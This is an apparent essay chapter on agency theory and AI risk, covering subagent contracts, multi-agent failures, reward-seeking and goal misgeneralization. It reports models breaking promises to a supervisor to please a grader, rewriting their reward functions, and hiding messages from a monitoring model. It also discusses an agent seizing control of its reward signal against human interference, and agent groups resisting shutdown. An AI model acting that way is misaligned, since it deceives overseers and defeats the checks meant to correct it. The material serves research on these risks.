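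John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agency, once argued that any unexploitable system with incomplete preferences behaves like a committee of utility maximisers, each with a veto. He used this to explain how a system can be unexploitable without being a maximiser. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) sets out this argument before attacking it. Wentworth's main example was a financial market. How a market responds to an offer depends on which traders have the money, which depends on earlier trades, so the market has no fixed preferences over its total holdings.

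The committee model is another as-if description, since a system can behave like a committee without containing anything that votes or negotiates. The model adds something only if the parts exist and can act independently.

### The case for a contract

Wentworth later gave up this position, and with David Lorell argued that the members of such a committee would do better to merge. For example, a committee of Ann and Ben might be about to receive one of two equally likely offers. One is worth +3 to Ann and −1 to Ben, the other −1 to Ann and +3 to Ben. Each vetoes the offer that hurts them, so both get nothing. If they agree in advance to accept either offer, each can expect 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = +1. The committee then behaves like a single agent that maximises the sum of its members' utilities, since either offer adds 2 to the sum.

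If Ann's offer has an 80% chance of arriving, Ben will refuse this contract, because he expects 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 from it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. Ann gives up her veto, and Ben tosses a coin at signing to decide whether he gives up his. Ann then expects 0.8 × 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = +1 and Ben expects 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = +0.2.

Wentworth and Lorell give an example about pizza. Both members of a group prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy and the other vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gives up its veto with a suitable probability, they can get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, while getting anchovy exactly as often as before. The same reasoning applies whenever a system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. The Fabergé egg, the egg less a dollar and the wedding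 album fit this pattern, so the argument is a problem for every preferential gap of the kind Thornley wants AI systems to have. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members have a reason to keep making such contracts until the group is a single utility maximiser.

They also list weaknesses in the argument. It assumes the members agree on how likely each offer is. If Ann and Ben each think the other's offer has an 80% chance of arriving, each expects −0.2 from accepting both, so neither signs the contract. They might, however, be able to bet on their disagreement. Bargaining over the contract can also break down. Most importantly, the members in the pizza example consider only the present trade when they vote, but look far ahead when they sign contracts.

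### Planning without merging

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replies that a single agent with incomplete preferences can get these gains just by planning. Suppose one agent cares about both Ann's and Ben's interests and has no way of trading them off. Before it knows which offer is coming, it has four plans:

| Plan | Expected value for Ann | Expected value for Ben |
|---|---|---|
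| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only Ann's offer | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only Ben's offer | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Accept both offers | +1 | +1 |

Refusing both offers is the only plan that is worse for both Ann and Ben than some other plan. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent rules out dominated plans like this one and may follow any of the rest. Petersen proves that agents using the rule avoid sure losses and don't pass up sure gains, even under uncertainty. The agent in the table no longer misses the improvement that Wentworth and Lorell identified, but it still has no preference among the three remaining plans. A maximiser of the sum would always accept both offers.

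Thornley makes a similar reply and adds a dilemma. If an agent can foresee the trades, it can plan as Petersen describes. If it can't, it never finds out what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Any pressure to change them has to come from someone more far-sighted, such as a designer, or from a training process. Wentworth and Lorell accept that it might come from there, but a designer who wants an AI to accept shutdown has a reason to preserve the gaps in its preferences.

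Completing an agent's preferences doesn't always help a short-sighted agent either. Suppose that half the time, choosing the album leads to an offer of the egg plus a dollar, and half the time, choosing the egg leads to an offer of the album plus a dollar. An agent that can't see ahead will miss an improvement half the time, whether it always picks the egg, always picks the album or tosses a coin.

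The objection that Thornley's rule completes an agent's preferences over time also applies to Petersen's rule. Petersen calls this effect trammelling and argues that it doesn't happen when the agent knows what choices may lie ahead, because the agent picks among permissible plans at the start and then carries one out. When the agent meets unforeseen options, the number of mutually incomparable options limits how complete its preferences can become. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a critic objected that the proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", since the agent commits itself at the first step instead of over time.

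The objection has some force for shutdown. Petersen's rule excludes dominated plans, but a plan that gives up a little to make the agent more likely to run for a long time need not be dominated. Thornley's proposal therefore needs the further conditions behind Neutrality+ to rule out such plans. Still, the contract argument doesn't show that a single capable agent must lose its preferential gaps. It is more convincing for groups whose members have separate interests and can bind themselves to an agreement.

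### What the group would maximise

If a group does become a single maximiser, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 limits what it can maximise. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences over the same lotteries satisfy them too.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

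The group's utility for any lottery L is then a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant:

U(L) = w₁u₁(L) + w₂u₂(L) + … + wₙuₙ(L) + c

The third condition means that the group's utility can depend only on how well each lottery does for the members. Mixing two lotteries averages each member's expected utility and must also average the group's, so the relationship must be linear. The weights could still be zero or negative, but they can all be positive if the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever some members prefer it and none prefer the other.

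The theorem doesn't determine the weights. If Ann and Ben each have a weight of 1, the group accepts both offers. If Ben has a weight of 4, Ann's offer scores 3 − 4 = −1 and Ben's scores −1 + 12 = 11, so the group accepts only Ben's. The theorem also assumes, rather than shows, that groups satisfy the axioms. Harsanyi thought he had found a new foundation for utilitarianism, but Amartya Sen objected that the result has little to do with social ethics (Fleurbaey and Mongin 2018). That dispute doesn't matter here, because this section uses the theorem only to describe what a unified group would be like.

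Disagreement about facts is a bigger obstacle. As Pivato explains, Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's result fails when members have different subjective probabilities. Suppose a project will be worth +3 to Ann and −5 to Ben if demand is high, and the reverse if it is low. Ann is 80% sure that demand will be high, and Ben is 80% sure that it will be low. Each expects 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = +1.4, so both vote for the project. But their utilities will add up to −2 whatever happens, so a group maximising the unweighted sum would reject it. Pivato calls such agreement "spurious unanimity", because it hides disagreement about both facts and values.

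Other departures from the conditions change the result less. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if a group's preferences come close to respecting its members' unanimous judgements, its utility function is close to a weighted sum. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend the theorem to members and groups with preferential gaps. In their version, sets of utility functions represent the preferences, and the group uses a set of aggregation rules instead of one fixed list of weights. A group can therefore respect its members' wishes without having a single utility function.

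### Goals that bargain

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks a weighted sum is a poor model of how a coalition should behave. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the only seat on a flight, and it is worth 1 to each of them. With equal weights, giving the seat to Ann, giving it to Ben and tossing a coin all score 1. With unequal weights, the same person always gets it. Either way, the group can't prefer the coin toss for its fairness, because that would violate independence. A weighted sum also gives members a reason to exaggerate how much they want things. Ngo therefore expects coalitions to prefer procedures that are hard to manipulate, such as letting one member cut a cake and the other choose a slice.

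In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo applies this idea to the goals within a single AI. He treats them as subagents that look after their own interests, and supposes that the agent also wants to make its goals more systematic. The goals bargain over how they should develop. He also assumes that outside incentives influence the bargaining but don't determine its outcome. A goal that gained influence early can then keep some of it even after other parts of the agent have become much more intelligent, just as childhood ambitions can still affect an adult's decisions.

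An agent made of parts might resist turning into a maximiser of one simple quantity. People would also have another way to influence it. A part with goals close to ours might gain bargaining power because it could warn people about the other parts, even if it never did so. Ngo hopes that a powerful AI might treat people as he treats his younger self, whose wishes he can easily satisfy now that he has more resources. He also warns against wishful thinking.

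Ngo himself raises the main objections to the coalitional view. He says it is speculative to credit parts of an AI with awareness of their own situation. He adds that training may change goals without giving them any chance to bargain, and that nothing obvious would stop a later version of the agent from breaking an earlier version's promises. *Hierarchical Agency* argues that researchers still have no good mathematical account of agents composed of agents. Without one, the coalitional view can't be used to predict which goals will win or how much influence the others will keep, so for now it yields fewer predictions than the expected-utility model.

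### AI as a set of services

In 2019, the engineer K. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford, proposed a model of advanced AI with no central agent. He argued that AI development tends to produce services, meaning systems that do bounded tasks with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another design circuits and another write software. Services could also develop new services. Together, they could do anything a general superintelligence could, without any one of them having long-term aims. People could compare competing designs from different services and decide which to use.

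Drexler's picture drops the assumptions of a single agent and a long horizon but keeps strong optimisation within each task. Whether it is safer depends on how people connect the services. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of separate systems that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. If linked, these systems could design dangerous compounds that none could have produced alone.

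A long horizon can reappear in the same way. In a standard type of reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward will follow. The actor may consider only the critic's score, and the critic never acts. But if the critic gave later rewards nearly full weight, it would score gathering resources first above starting work immediately, as in the earlier example. The actor would then gather resources, so together the two would plan for the long term.

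Developers have also had strong reasons to build general agents, which can adapt to new tasks without waiting for a person. Groups of advanced agents were rare when Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025, but by late 2026 AI laboratories were running large teams of them. These agents may divide the work as Drexler's services would, but a general model in one role could often fill the others too. Drexler's boundaries then depend on the instructions and permissions people give each agent, rather than on what it can do.

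### When systems fail together

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by what the members want. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome even though another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when competing sellers keep prices high. None of these failures requires a unified maximiser. Aligning each agent with its own user doesn't prevent conflict between users.

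To demonstrate miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for giving way to emergency vehicles, which require pulling over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which require pulling over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described road scenes to both models, which then chose what to do. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers built the clash into the training, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often such clashes would happen on real roads. But the result shows that two systems can fail to coordinate even when each follows sensible rules.

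Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating, but they are less optimistic about conflict. In the GovSim benchmark, groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Each agent could gain by taking more, but the resource collapsed if they all took too much. Even with the best of the 15 models tested, the resource survived in only 54% of runs. In other simulations, language models controlled eight countries, and all five models tested showed some escalation even when peaceful options were available. These models are old and newer ones may behave better, but greater ability doesn't remove an agent's reason to take more than its share.

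Simple programs may already collude. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with competition. They think this strongly suggests that the programs had adapted to collude. The figures are more persuasive than a simulation because they come from a real market, but they don't show the reasoning that led to the higher margins.

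Patient sellers might keep prices high without communicating. Suppose two stations each earn 3 a day if both charge high prices and 2 if both charge low prices. If only one cuts its price, it earns 4 that day, and the other then charges low prices for ever. With a discount factor γ, keeping prices high is worth 3/(1 − γ), while cutting them is worth 4 + 2γ/(1 − γ). High prices are worth more when γ is above 0.5. So collusion, like gathering resources, may depend on how far ahead the agents look.

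Collusion could also undermine safety plans that use one AI to monitor another. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model hid a message in ordinary-looking text for a second model to decode while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and GPT-2 never. Success rates rose significantly when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked. The researchers had told the models to hide messages, so the results don't show whether models would choose to do so on their own.

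### Losing control without a takeover

In the classic risk argument, an AI takes power because power helps it achieve its goal. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AIs make no coordinated attempt to gain power. They start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well today partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct control, but being needed protects their interests even when nobody is consciously defending them.

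If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at almost all work, this protection weakens. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions will lose business to firms that don't. People will have less reason to learn skills that AI is about to replace, which speeds up the change. A state that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies will depend less on its citizens, and those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Efforts to protect people's position in one area may therefore fail because people have already lost influence in another.

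Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%. Total wages stay the same, since 0.06 × 10 = 0.6, but workers now receive only a small part of the economy's output. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

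This argument doesn't need any AI to have complete preferences or a long horizon. It still relies on optimisation, but much of that comes from competition between firms and states, which rewards those that hand over more decisions to machines. Making each AI do what its owner wants would not be enough, because the owners face this competition too. An off switch that works for every individual system wouldn't help much either if anyone who used it would lose out to competitors.

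The argument's weak point is the claim that people could not stop the process. People may keep their income by owning shares or through redistribution, and they start out in control of governments and the police. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could remain rich for a long time, but argue that economic pressure would wear down the institutions that protect their wealth. They describe plausible mechanisms for this but do not estimate how strong each one is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios, and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long enough interruption would give people time to change taxes, laws and patterns of ownership while governments still depended on them.

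### When one maximiser describes a group

We can sometimes treat a group as a single agent without losing much accuracy. This works best when members share beliefs, have settled how much weight each one's interests get, and can't easily break their agreement. A team of AI agents working for one user may come close to meeting these conditions, since developers can give them all the same goal, but a market of competing firms usually doesn't.

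Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing goals to a group only when this helps to predict its behaviour. A single termite doesn't seem to be trying to build a mound, but we can predict a good deal about a colony by treating it as if it were. Similarly, a group of moderation programs might steer a social network's users towards certain political views, although each program only filters posts or tries to increase engagement. In early 2025 the team knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a collective agent that posed an obvious risk.

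Even an accurate description of the group can omit what people need to know to intervene. We can predict the prices of two colluding petrol stations by assuming that the pair maximises joint profit. But this leaves out each station's incentive to undercut the other, which a regulator could use to break up the collusion. Describing a group of AI agents as a single agent also doesn't show how its members will respond to shutdown. If each of 100 agents independently accepts shutdown 99% of the time, there is only a 37% chance that they all will. If the agents are copies of one model, their failures are unlikely to be independent, so the whole group might comply or resist together.

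A group can also produce results that none of its members was aiming for. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other's until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. Treating the pair as one maximiser would require assuming that it preferred this price, whereas the two pricing rules explain the price completely.

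## Agents whose aims come from training

People wrote the rules of the two Amazon pricing programs, so anyone who read both could have foreseen the $24 million textbook. With a neural network, developers instead choose a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the network until the network scores well, so nobody writes the rules it follows. Whatever the trained network pursues is its learned objective. The classic risk argument assumes an agent that already has a fixed aim, and does not settle whether training produces such an agent.

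### What a reward changes

It is tempting to assume that an agent trained on a reward will want that reward. Alexander Turner, who led the work on power-seeking theorems, argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Imagine a cleaning robot that can put a piece of rubbish in the bin or leave it on the floor, and a trainer who presses a reward button whenever it uses the bin. In a simple version of the training methods Turner discusses, each press changes the robot's network as follows:

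θ ← θ + α × r × ∇ log π(a)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, α is the step size, r is the reward and π(a) is the probability of the action the robot took. The last term is the direction in which to change θ to make that action more likely. Suppose θ contains one number for each action, both numbers are 0, and the chance of an action is proportional to e raised to its number. The robot then uses the bin half the time. With α and r both 1, a single press moves the two numbers to 0.5 and −0.5, and the chance of using the bin rises to 73%. The reward appears only as a multiplier in this calculation, so the robot need not observe it.

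In a large network, the update strengthens whatever internal processing led to the action. Turner compares this to eating pizza with friends. The taste is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as the thought that the pizza shop is nearby. Someone who was thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be might come to care more about reward itself, but the reward doesn't create that thought. A robot whose processing was about rubbish and bins gets better at dealing with them. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

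Turner argues, against the objection that training selects for high reward, that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only red object in the room is the bin, a robot that wants reward, one that wants rubbish in bins and one that wants rubbish in red objects all score the same. Similarly, few people make passing on their genes their aim, even though evolution selected for it. Proofs that reinforcement learning converges on the policy with the highest reward rely on conditions that don't hold for an agent that avoids dangerous experiments.

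Turner had not analysed language models, which learn from large amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. He had argued that a system was unlikely to learn to seek reward because it wouldn't know about reward early in training, but he later withdrew this argument. Language models have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so they may have thoughts about it that training can strengthen.

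### Why a capable agent might pursue reward anyway

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a very different conclusion about an agent that keeps receiving rewards and has to work out what they mean. Cohen explained the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In one example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses explain all the agent's past rewards equally well: that reward is the number on the box, and that it is the number the camera reads.

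The agent can test what determines its reward by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper. An agent that maximises future reward then has a reason to control the camera permanently and to stop anyone from interfering. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera. The agent could always use more energy to protect the camera better, even against a comet.

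The argument has six assumptions:

- The agent comes up with hypotheses about its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it seeks information that is worth having.
- It does not start out thinking the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
- Testing the hypotheses is cheap.
- Some available course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward.
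- An agent this advanced will defeat less capable opponents, including people, whenever winning is possible.

The third assumption fails for some systems. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.6 per step for 1,000 steps if it works as intended, and 1 per step if the camera hypothesis is true and it takes control. If it gives that hypothesis a probability of 10%, testing it is worth 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40, far more than the one step of reward lost by testing. If the probability is one in a million, the test is worth only 0.0004 and the agent won't run it. Cohen puts chess programs in this low-probability case, because the hypothesis that a computer on Earth is simulating their game is far more complicated than the hypothesis that they get reward for winning.

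Cohen also argued, in reply to Turner, that an agent that must succeed at a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. The agent can then interfere with that observation. Cohen finds it hard to believe that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to get reward. He argues that people have not evolved to take advantage of sperm banks because evolution is slow and selects only on what actually happens. By contrast, a training algorithm with a model of the world could test policies in imagined situations and discard those that sacrifice reward.

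The two arguments concern different agents. Cohen assumes an agent that chooses its actions to maximise whatever its reward turns out to be, and Turner doubts that training usually produces such an agent. A model that developers train and then freeze receives no reward in use, so Cohen's argument applies to it only if it treats some other signal, such as a user's thanks, as reward. But an agent may need to work out what counts as success in order to be broadly competent, as Cohen's video games show. Turner's cleaning robot never has to do this.

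### Measuring reward-seeking in language models

When the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, rewards what users want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves just like one that tries to satisfy users. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these aims by changing what models believed. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training.

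The team trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The team put these preferences in documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

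| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The early version's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second, and the late version's were about 68 times as high. Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users or leadership grew during training, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. Training that taught another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

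This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend heavily on what it thinks a grader wants. It doesn't show that the model values approval for its own sake, since a model could seek approval to protect some other aim. It also doesn't meet Turner's stricter standard, under which a reward optimiser reliably prefers reward to a finished task when it can have only one. In 2024, Anthropic researchers gave models opportunities to rewrite their own reward function, and the models did so in well under 1% of trials.

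### Four accounts of what training produces

If a trained system doesn't automatically aim at reward, something else must explain what it does in new situations. Suppose every bin in the cleaning robot's training was red and stood in an office. The robot then moves to a building with green bins, a red letter tray and a kitchen.

| What training produced | Does a single utility function describe it? | What the robot does in the new building |
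|---|---|---|
| An internal optimiser | Yes, if it searches with one stable objective | Finds new ways to reach its objective, which may not be tidiness |
| A proxy goal | Often, but the function is not the intended one | Puts rubbish in the red letter tray |
| A bundle of context-dependent drives | Only if the function also depends on the context | Tidies the offices and may ignore the kitchen |
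| A learned character | Perhaps one for each character | Does what a conscientious cleaner would do, unless something prompts a different character |

The accounts can overlap, since an internal optimiser could search for ways to achieve a proxy goal.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) developed the first account in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search for anything. A training algorithm is an optimiser, and it could produce a network that is also an optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. The mesa-optimiser's objective only needs to work well in training, so it may differ from the reward.

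This account is the closest to the expected-utility model, and the most worrying, because a system that searches can find plans that nobody saw in training. Hubinger and colleagues assume that searching gives a system a coherent objective, though they accept in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

### Keys, coins and cheese

The best-known experiments on proxy goals are several years old and used small networks playing simple games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to collect keys and open chests in a maze. Each key opened one chest, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.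 It sometimes tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it had already collected.

They also proposed a test of whether it makes sense to credit such an agent with a goal. For a path τ through the maze, they compare

Σ p(τ | R) × η(R) and Σ p(τ | d) × η(d)

The first sum is the probability of the path if it comes from an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the second is its probability if it comes from some arbitrary policy d. The weights η are the prior plausibility of each reward function or policy. In a small grid, a path leading straight to the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9% of coming from an agent with a goal. The path of a policy that had memorised its moves and got stuck had a 7% probability of coming from such an agent. Each reward function in this test had a single square as its goal, which avoids the problem that any behaviour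 fits some utility function.

A goal that fits an agent's behaviour may not fit the whole system. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had an actor to choose its moves and a critic to score them, and the two had learned different proxies. The critic gave the highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, but when the researchers made that wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

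More varied training often corrected the error. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, which was supposed to find cheese, kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

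Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why rare exceptions in training may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible score therefore can't rule this agent out, even though it could fail completely once the cheese is never in the corner.

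A proposed remedy is to choose training mazes by regret, the difference between the agent's score and the best possible score. If the agent ignores the cheese, this method keeps moving the cheese until the agent learns to pursue it. Any policy whose worst regret is within 0.01 of the lowest achievable will score within 0.01 of the best in any mixture of the available mazes. In experiments, current versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training, though they sometimes failed. The guarantee holds only if developers can generate the cases that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal and score those cases correctly.

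Researchers have since moved from collecting examples to trying to predict them. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in more than 100 ways and tests each in over 250 unfamiliar environments to see whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict what it will pursue. Levine regards a theory that could predict this as an important goal for AI safety.

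Thorstad considers such examples too mild to support predictions of catastrophe. He also expects these errors to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations, as happens with people. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and leave the chests shut, it said no and explained that keys earn no points. But a system can understand the intended goal without pursuing it. The late version of o3 sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning and broke its promise anyway.

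### Drives and characters

Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory from the view of reward in Turner's essay. A shard is a piece of learned processing that becomes active in certain situations and steers the system towards certain results. The cleaning robot might have one shard that responds to paper on a carpet and another that responds to a full bin. Unlike the members of a committee of subagents, shards need not bargain or have complete preferences of their own. The theory predicts that a system's behaviour in a new situation will depend on which shards the situation activates, and therefore on which past situations the new one resembles.

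A single utility function can describe such a system only if it includes the context. The robot may value a tidy floor highly in an office and hardly at all in a kitchen. Højmark and colleagues similarly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. A model might rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary conversation, yet reason about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training. The weakness of shard theory is that it doesn't specify how many drives a system has or how strong they are, so it can explain most behaviour after the fact.

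The fourth account applies to language models. A base model learns to predict text written by many people, so it can continue a text in the manner of many different characters. Developers then train it further to be an assistant, often with the aim of shaping its personality and values. On this account, later training mostly selects and adjusts a character the model could already play. Outside training, the model will do what that character would do, and a prompt that suggests a different character may change its apparent aims. Researchers can test how stable those aims are by asking the model to choose between outcomes in varied settings.

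This account predicts that rewarding one kind of bad behaviour can encourage others, because a character who cheats on tests may also lie. Højmark and colleagues report earlier studies in which models trained to exploit their reward became more likely to misbehave in response to unrelated prompts. The effect was weaker when the training prompts presented the exploit as intended behaviour. This fits the idea that the model was learning what sort of character it was playing, since someone who follows instructions isn't a cheat. But the results also fit another explanation that Højmark and colleagues offer, in which the model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly.

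A character can also have an unwelcome aim. Many of the texts language models learn from describe clever AIs that seek reward. Turner now thinks a model that sees itself as a clever AI might do the same, which is one reason he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Reward would then be one of the character's aims, rather than an aim the training algorithm had automatically instilled.

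### Do trained networks plan?

In 2019, the evidence for internal optimisers was indirect. Engineers had built planning procedures into networks, and Hubinger and colleagues argued that a network could learn a similar procedure by itself. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the internal activity of the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which can choose strong moves without a separate search. In positions with one clearly best continuation, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from this activity 92% of the time. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues found that a network trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, formed internal plans of where the boxes would go. When they altered these plans, the network's moves changed.

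So networks can learn to plan without anyone programming them to. But these plans concern results within a game and don't show that a network has one objective that would carry over to other settings. Højmark and colleagues describe related findings from Anthropic about a language model, Claude Fable 5, which represents training environments differently according to how easy they are to exploit. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This representation therefore affects what the model does, but it could be part of an internal search, a drive or a character.

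Jonathan Richens and colleagues approached the question mathematically. Levine explains the idea behind their first result with an agent that chooses between two treatments. A hidden factor determines which one works. Suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients when the factor is present, treatment B cures 60% when it is absent, and neither works otherwise. If the factor is present with probability p, the agent should choose A when 0.9p exceeds 0.6(1 − p), that is, when p is above 0.4. An observer who varies p and sees the agent switch at 0.4 can infer, without looking inside it, that it treats A as 1.5 times as effective as B.

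Richens and Everitt showed that repeating this procedure recovers an approximate causal model from any agent that performs nearly optimally under many changes to its environment. Their theorem covers decisions that don't alter the parts of the environment that affect the agent's score. In 2025, Richens, Everitt and Abel extended the idea to goals with several steps. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of these goals, the probabilities of what happens after each action can be estimated from its policy alone. For goals made of n steps in sequence, the maximum error in each estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so it is about a tenth as large for 100 steps as the formula gives for one. The result holds even for agents that usually fail.

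The theorem counts against the idea that a broadly competent agent could work from reflexes that contain no information about the world. It does not show how the agent represents that information. It also does not identify the agent's own aims, because the observer in these tests already knows the utility function or sets the goals. Levine points out that the same behaviour is compatible with many pairings of a world model and a goal. An internal optimiser, a bundle of drives and a learned character could all satisfy the theorem.

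### Do mixed aims become one?

If training gives an agent several aims, the expected-utility model might still describe what the agent becomes later. Suppose an assistant program has one drive when it shops and another when it plans journeys. When shopping, it will spend five minutes of its user's time to save £1. When planning, it will pay £1 to save one minute. If it does each once, its user ends up with the same money and four fewer minutes. An assistant that reflects on its behaviour could notice the loss and adopt a single exchange rate between time and money.

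Further training can also make one consideration more important than the rest. Højmark and colleagues found this on average for o3's grader, though the strength of the trend varied between sets of tasks. Cohen expects better training algorithms to push further this way by eliminating anything that reduces reward. But training can only correct differences that affect the score. A reward-seeker that correctly anticipates the grader will score as well as a model with the intended aim, so more training of the same kind does not favour one over the other. It might teach the model more about what graders reward without changing its aim.

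Reflection may lead an agent to keep its mixed aims or to unite them. Turner expects a reflective agent to protect what it already cares about, and an agent that cares about several things has a reason to protect them all. The assistant must stop wasting time, but it can still care about both time and money.

Removing the inconsistency also does not determine which aim the assistant will end up with, because any single exchange rate would prevent the loss. If it comes to value a pound at ten minutes, it will keep hunting for bargains and refuse to pay for faster journeys. If it values a pound at half a minute, it will pay for the journeys and ignore the bargains. Both versions satisfy the axioms, so knowing that the assistant will become coherent is not enough to predict which one it will become.

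## How well a utility function describes current language models

Researchers can give a language model thousands of choices and test whether any single utility function fits its answers. They can then observe how the model behaves when it has a task to finish. So far, utility functions have fitted models' answers much better than their behaviour on tasks.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

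Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first.

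A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers let each outcome's utility vary around an average. If outcome x has mean utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot has a mean of 1, another outcome has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the parrot 84% of the time.

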